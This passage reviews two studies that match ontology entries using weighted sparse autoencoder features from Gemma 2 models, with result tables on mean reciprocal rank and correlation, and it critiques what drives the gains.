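Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, tested this on ontologies and several other kinds of data. They run each entry through a language model along with some context from its ontology, average the SAE features over the entry's tokens, and give rare features more weight, using essentially the same formula that Chen and colleagues applied to neurons. The program then ranks the entries of the other ontology by cosine similarity. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, where a correct entry in first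 place counts as 1, in second place as 1/2, and so on. These are some results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Alignment | Text matching | Raw activations | SAE, no weights | SAE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse to human anatomy | 0.734 | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.886 |
| Two disease vocabularies | 0.779 | 0.701 | 0.696 | 0.817 |
| YAGO to Wikidata classes | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.872 | 0.962 |
| Conference terms, Chinese to English | 0.230 | 0.650 | 0.404 | 0.754 |

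The weights matter more than the SAE. Without the weights, the SAE features did no better than raw activations on most tasks, because a few features that are active on almost everything dominated the comparison. One of these, labelled "mathematical or programming notation", is active on 99% of ordinary tokens. With the weights, the Chinese word for "fee" matched "fee for conference" mainly through a feature for fees and payments, and the correct entry rose from 40th place to first.

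The advantage over simpler methods is smaller than it appears in the table. Removing the direction that raw activations share most raises their score on the Chinese terms to 0.760, slightly above the weighted SAE. About half of the correct pairs in the two biomedical tasks have identical names, and every entry tested had a counterpart. Similarity can lead a program to the right area of an ontology, but it doesn't reliably separate a concept from a more general one. For example, the Chinese term for "has first name" matched "has name" ahead of the correct entry.

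O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, used translation to filter the features. Their data were 16 ontologies about academic conferences, with 174 known pairs of equivalent classes. They turned each class into a short text that listed its relations, such as "Author is a SuperClassOf Presenter", and translated it into French and Chinese. They recorded the SAE features that each version activated in Gemma 2 2B and kept only those that the English text shared with its translation. Then they measured how well the similarity of two classes predicted whether they were a known pair, averaged over all layers:

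| Text | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Long | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

English alone explained almost none of the variation, and even the best result explains only about 15%. O'Reilly and colleagues interpret the improvement as a sign that the filter removes features tied to one language and leaves purer concepts. But the surviving features don't look like concepts. For the class "Author", the three that remained had automatic labels about the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N". Many equivalent classes also have the same name in both ontologies, as "Author" does, so features for particular words could produce some of the correlation. Replacing the class names with synonyms before the comparison would show how much these features contribute.
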